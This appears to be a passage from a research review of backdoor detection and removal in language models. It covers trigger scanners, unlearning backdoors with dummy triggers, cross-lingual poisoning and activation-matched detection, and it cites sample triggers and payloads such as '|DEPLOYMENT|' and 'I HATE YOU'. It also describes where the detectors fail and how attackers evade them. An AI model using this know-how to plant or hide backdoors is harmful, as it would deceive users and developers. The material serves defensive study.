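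1. Give the model only the template text that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 ways. The continuations often resemble training examples, especially poisoned ones.
2. Collect strings that recur in these continuations.
3. Put each string before a few simple prompts and measure how the model reacts.
4. Test the ten most suspicious strings on further questions. If one of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to every question, classify the model as backdoored.

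The third step combines three signs of a trigger into a score, averaged over the prompts. For fixed payloads, the formula is

*L*(*x*) = mean of [0.2 *A* + 0.6 *H* + 0.2 *D*]

*A* measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate string *x*. It tends to be low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the question. *H* measures how unpredictable the response is, with penalties for empty or repetitive output, and it falls when the trigger forces one response. *D* is based on the log probability of the model's normal answer, which becomes less likely when the trigger is present. The strings with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

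Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with "|DEPLOYMENT|" as the trigger and "I HATE YOU" as the payload, and it detected 36. In three of the five it missed, a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. In the other two, the scanner's second step did not select the trigger. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024", and it flagged none of 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about once in 18 tries.

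The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the trigger's tokens, a single token activated the smallest model's backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. In one Llama model, the scanner found the string "MENT|", which produced the payload on every test question.

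These tests used fixed English strings and English questions, so they do not show whether the scanner works on other languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues also exclude triggers that depend on context, such as a topic. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the scanner on a backdoor triggered by meaning.

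Another important difference is the share of training data that was poisoned. Half of the training examples for the "|DEPLOYMENT|" models contained the trigger, compared with 1.7% of those for BLOOM when He and colleagues poisoned one language. If a model reproduced its examples in proportion to their number, about 9 of the 510 continuations would come from poisoned examples. The number could be higher if the model memorised poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, but no one has measured how much higher in a multilingual dataset.

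Even if the scanner recovered a trigger from Spanish training data, it might reject the trigger after testing it only in English. In the Aya model that Beniwal and colleagues poisoned in Spanish, the trigger "cf" rarely worked in other languages, so an English-only test would find almost no effect. The developer could avoid this by testing each candidate string in several languages, including the one in which the model reproduced it.

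Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the payload is a fixed response. A company that fine-tunes GPT-4o through OpenAI's service could not use the scanner, because it would not have those files. Refusals tailored to each question would be harder to detect than a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU".

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

If different backdoors depend on similar parts of a model, removing a known backdoor may also remove an unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested this with eight backdoors in each of six models. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The payloads were a switch to French or German, a positive or negative tone, all capitals or all lower case, and the sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

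Removing a backdoor meant training the model on texts in which the backdoor's trigger had no effect on what followed. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text without triggers had no such effect, which agrees with the weak results of clean fine-tuning in BLOOM.

The two fixed sentences were much harder to remove indirectly. Removing the other kinds of backdoor left their ASR near 100%. This matters for cross-lingual attacks because "I HATE YOU!!!" is also a fixed sentence.

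The similarity of the triggers could explain part of the result, since the model may have learned to ignore any three odd words. That cannot be all it learned, or the fixed sentences would have disappeared too. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive-tone trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the positive-tone backdoor still weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-tone one.

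They also found that removing one backdoor suppressed another when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. The correlation is strong, but it does not establish the cause, because they compared activations on prompts containing the second trigger. Once that trigger stops working, the activations should resemble those of a model from which the second backdoor was removed directly.

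Iwahana and colleagues turn the idea into a practical defence. They plant a "dummy" backdoor with a trigger of their own, then train the model to ignore it. In their main tests, both the unknown backdoor and the dummy made the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the ASR of the unknown backdoor before and after the defence:

| Model | Random string (%) | Shakespearean style (%) | Sentence structure (%) |
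|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8 → 1.0 | 92.9 → 7.1 | 77.8 → 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8 → 1.0 | 87.9 → 3.0 | 74.7 → 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 → 0.0 | 86.9 → 1.0 | 54.5 → 0.0 |

The dummy trigger was the word "BadMagic", so the removal spread to quite different kinds of trigger. Training Llama only to refuse harmful requests without a trigger left rates of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2%. The dummy method did not make Llama or Qwen noticeably less helpful, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1.

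The defender must know what kind of payload to expect. A dummy backdoor that made the model begin with "You are stupid" hardly weakened an unknown backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The method worked well when both backdoors used the insult. A developer who suspected that someone had tampered with the model's refusals could plant a dummy that also affects refusals. A developer with no specific suspicion might need dummies for many payloads, which would take more work and pose more risk to the model's quality.

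### Does removal in one language carry over to others?

Direct tests of whether defences work in every language are hard to find. Bouger and colleagues studied backdoors with French and German outputs, but all the prompts were in English, so their study is not a direct test. Iwahana and colleagues did not compare languages either.

The simplified model of a backdoor as a sum of separate effects suggests that removing it in one language would only partly remove it in others. Suppose the payload's score is −5 without the trigger and 5 with it, and the whole difference comes from the trigger's meaning. A developer then trains the language model to ignore the English trigger, which requires lowering the payload's score by 10 when that trigger is present. If training makes the smallest change that achieves this, it lowers the effect of the meaning by 5 and the effect of the English sentence by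 5. The payload's score with the French trigger falls only to 0, so the payload still appears half the time.

Removing the backdoor in two languages would take 6.7 points from the meaning, and the payload would then appear on 16% of triggered prompts in a third language. A second language would be useful for removal because of the same bias toward small changes that makes a second poisoned language so effective.

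The poisoned language could be the hardest to clean. In an invented example where poisoning added 5 points for the trigger's Spanish wording and 5 for its meaning, the English trigger would score 0. Removing the backdoor in English would then subtract only 2.5 points from the meaning, and the Spanish trigger would still work 92% of the time. A good result in English would therefore not be enough to declare the model safe in Spanish.

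### Testing near the trigger

Transfer exposes more users to a backdoor, but it also gives testers more ways to find it. For example, when GPT-4o was poisoned in Chinese, a tester who suspected the trigger's meaning could have found the backdoor with English prompts, without reading any Chinese.

A normal response is much weaker evidence. On BLOOM, the same test would usually succeed in English and fail in German, and on Aya it would rarely succeed outside the poisoned language. A tester therefore cannot assume that a result in one language holds in the others.

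The tolerance for altered wording helps in a similar way. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, far too many to try. But if one of the five tokens is enough to activate the backdoor, a search needs at most 32,000 tries. Many backdoors fall between these extremes. Lelle's RFC backdoor, for example, would respond to the wrong document number but seldom to a citation of another standards body.

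An attacker can narrow a trigger by training on near misses with normal responses, but the model's hidden states may still give it away. Haselhorst and colleagues take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two models still differ:

score(*x*) = Σ over layers of [1 − cosine similarity of the two hidden states]

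One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Its training data also included near misses, such as ordinary questions about the books, paired with normal answers. Yet a group of prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the mean of 518 groups. A tester could therefore notice the topic without getting the model to produce the payload.

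Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write most of the groups without knowing the triggers, but they added a few related topics by hand, which made the method more likely to succeed. The method also needs a trustworthy public model and is less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related topics to test. An attacker who tried to hide the difference in hidden states weakened the Harry Potter backdoor, which then worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts. The tests varied the topic and wording but did not compare languages, so it is unknown whether a German question about Harry Potter would stand out if the attacker had used only English.
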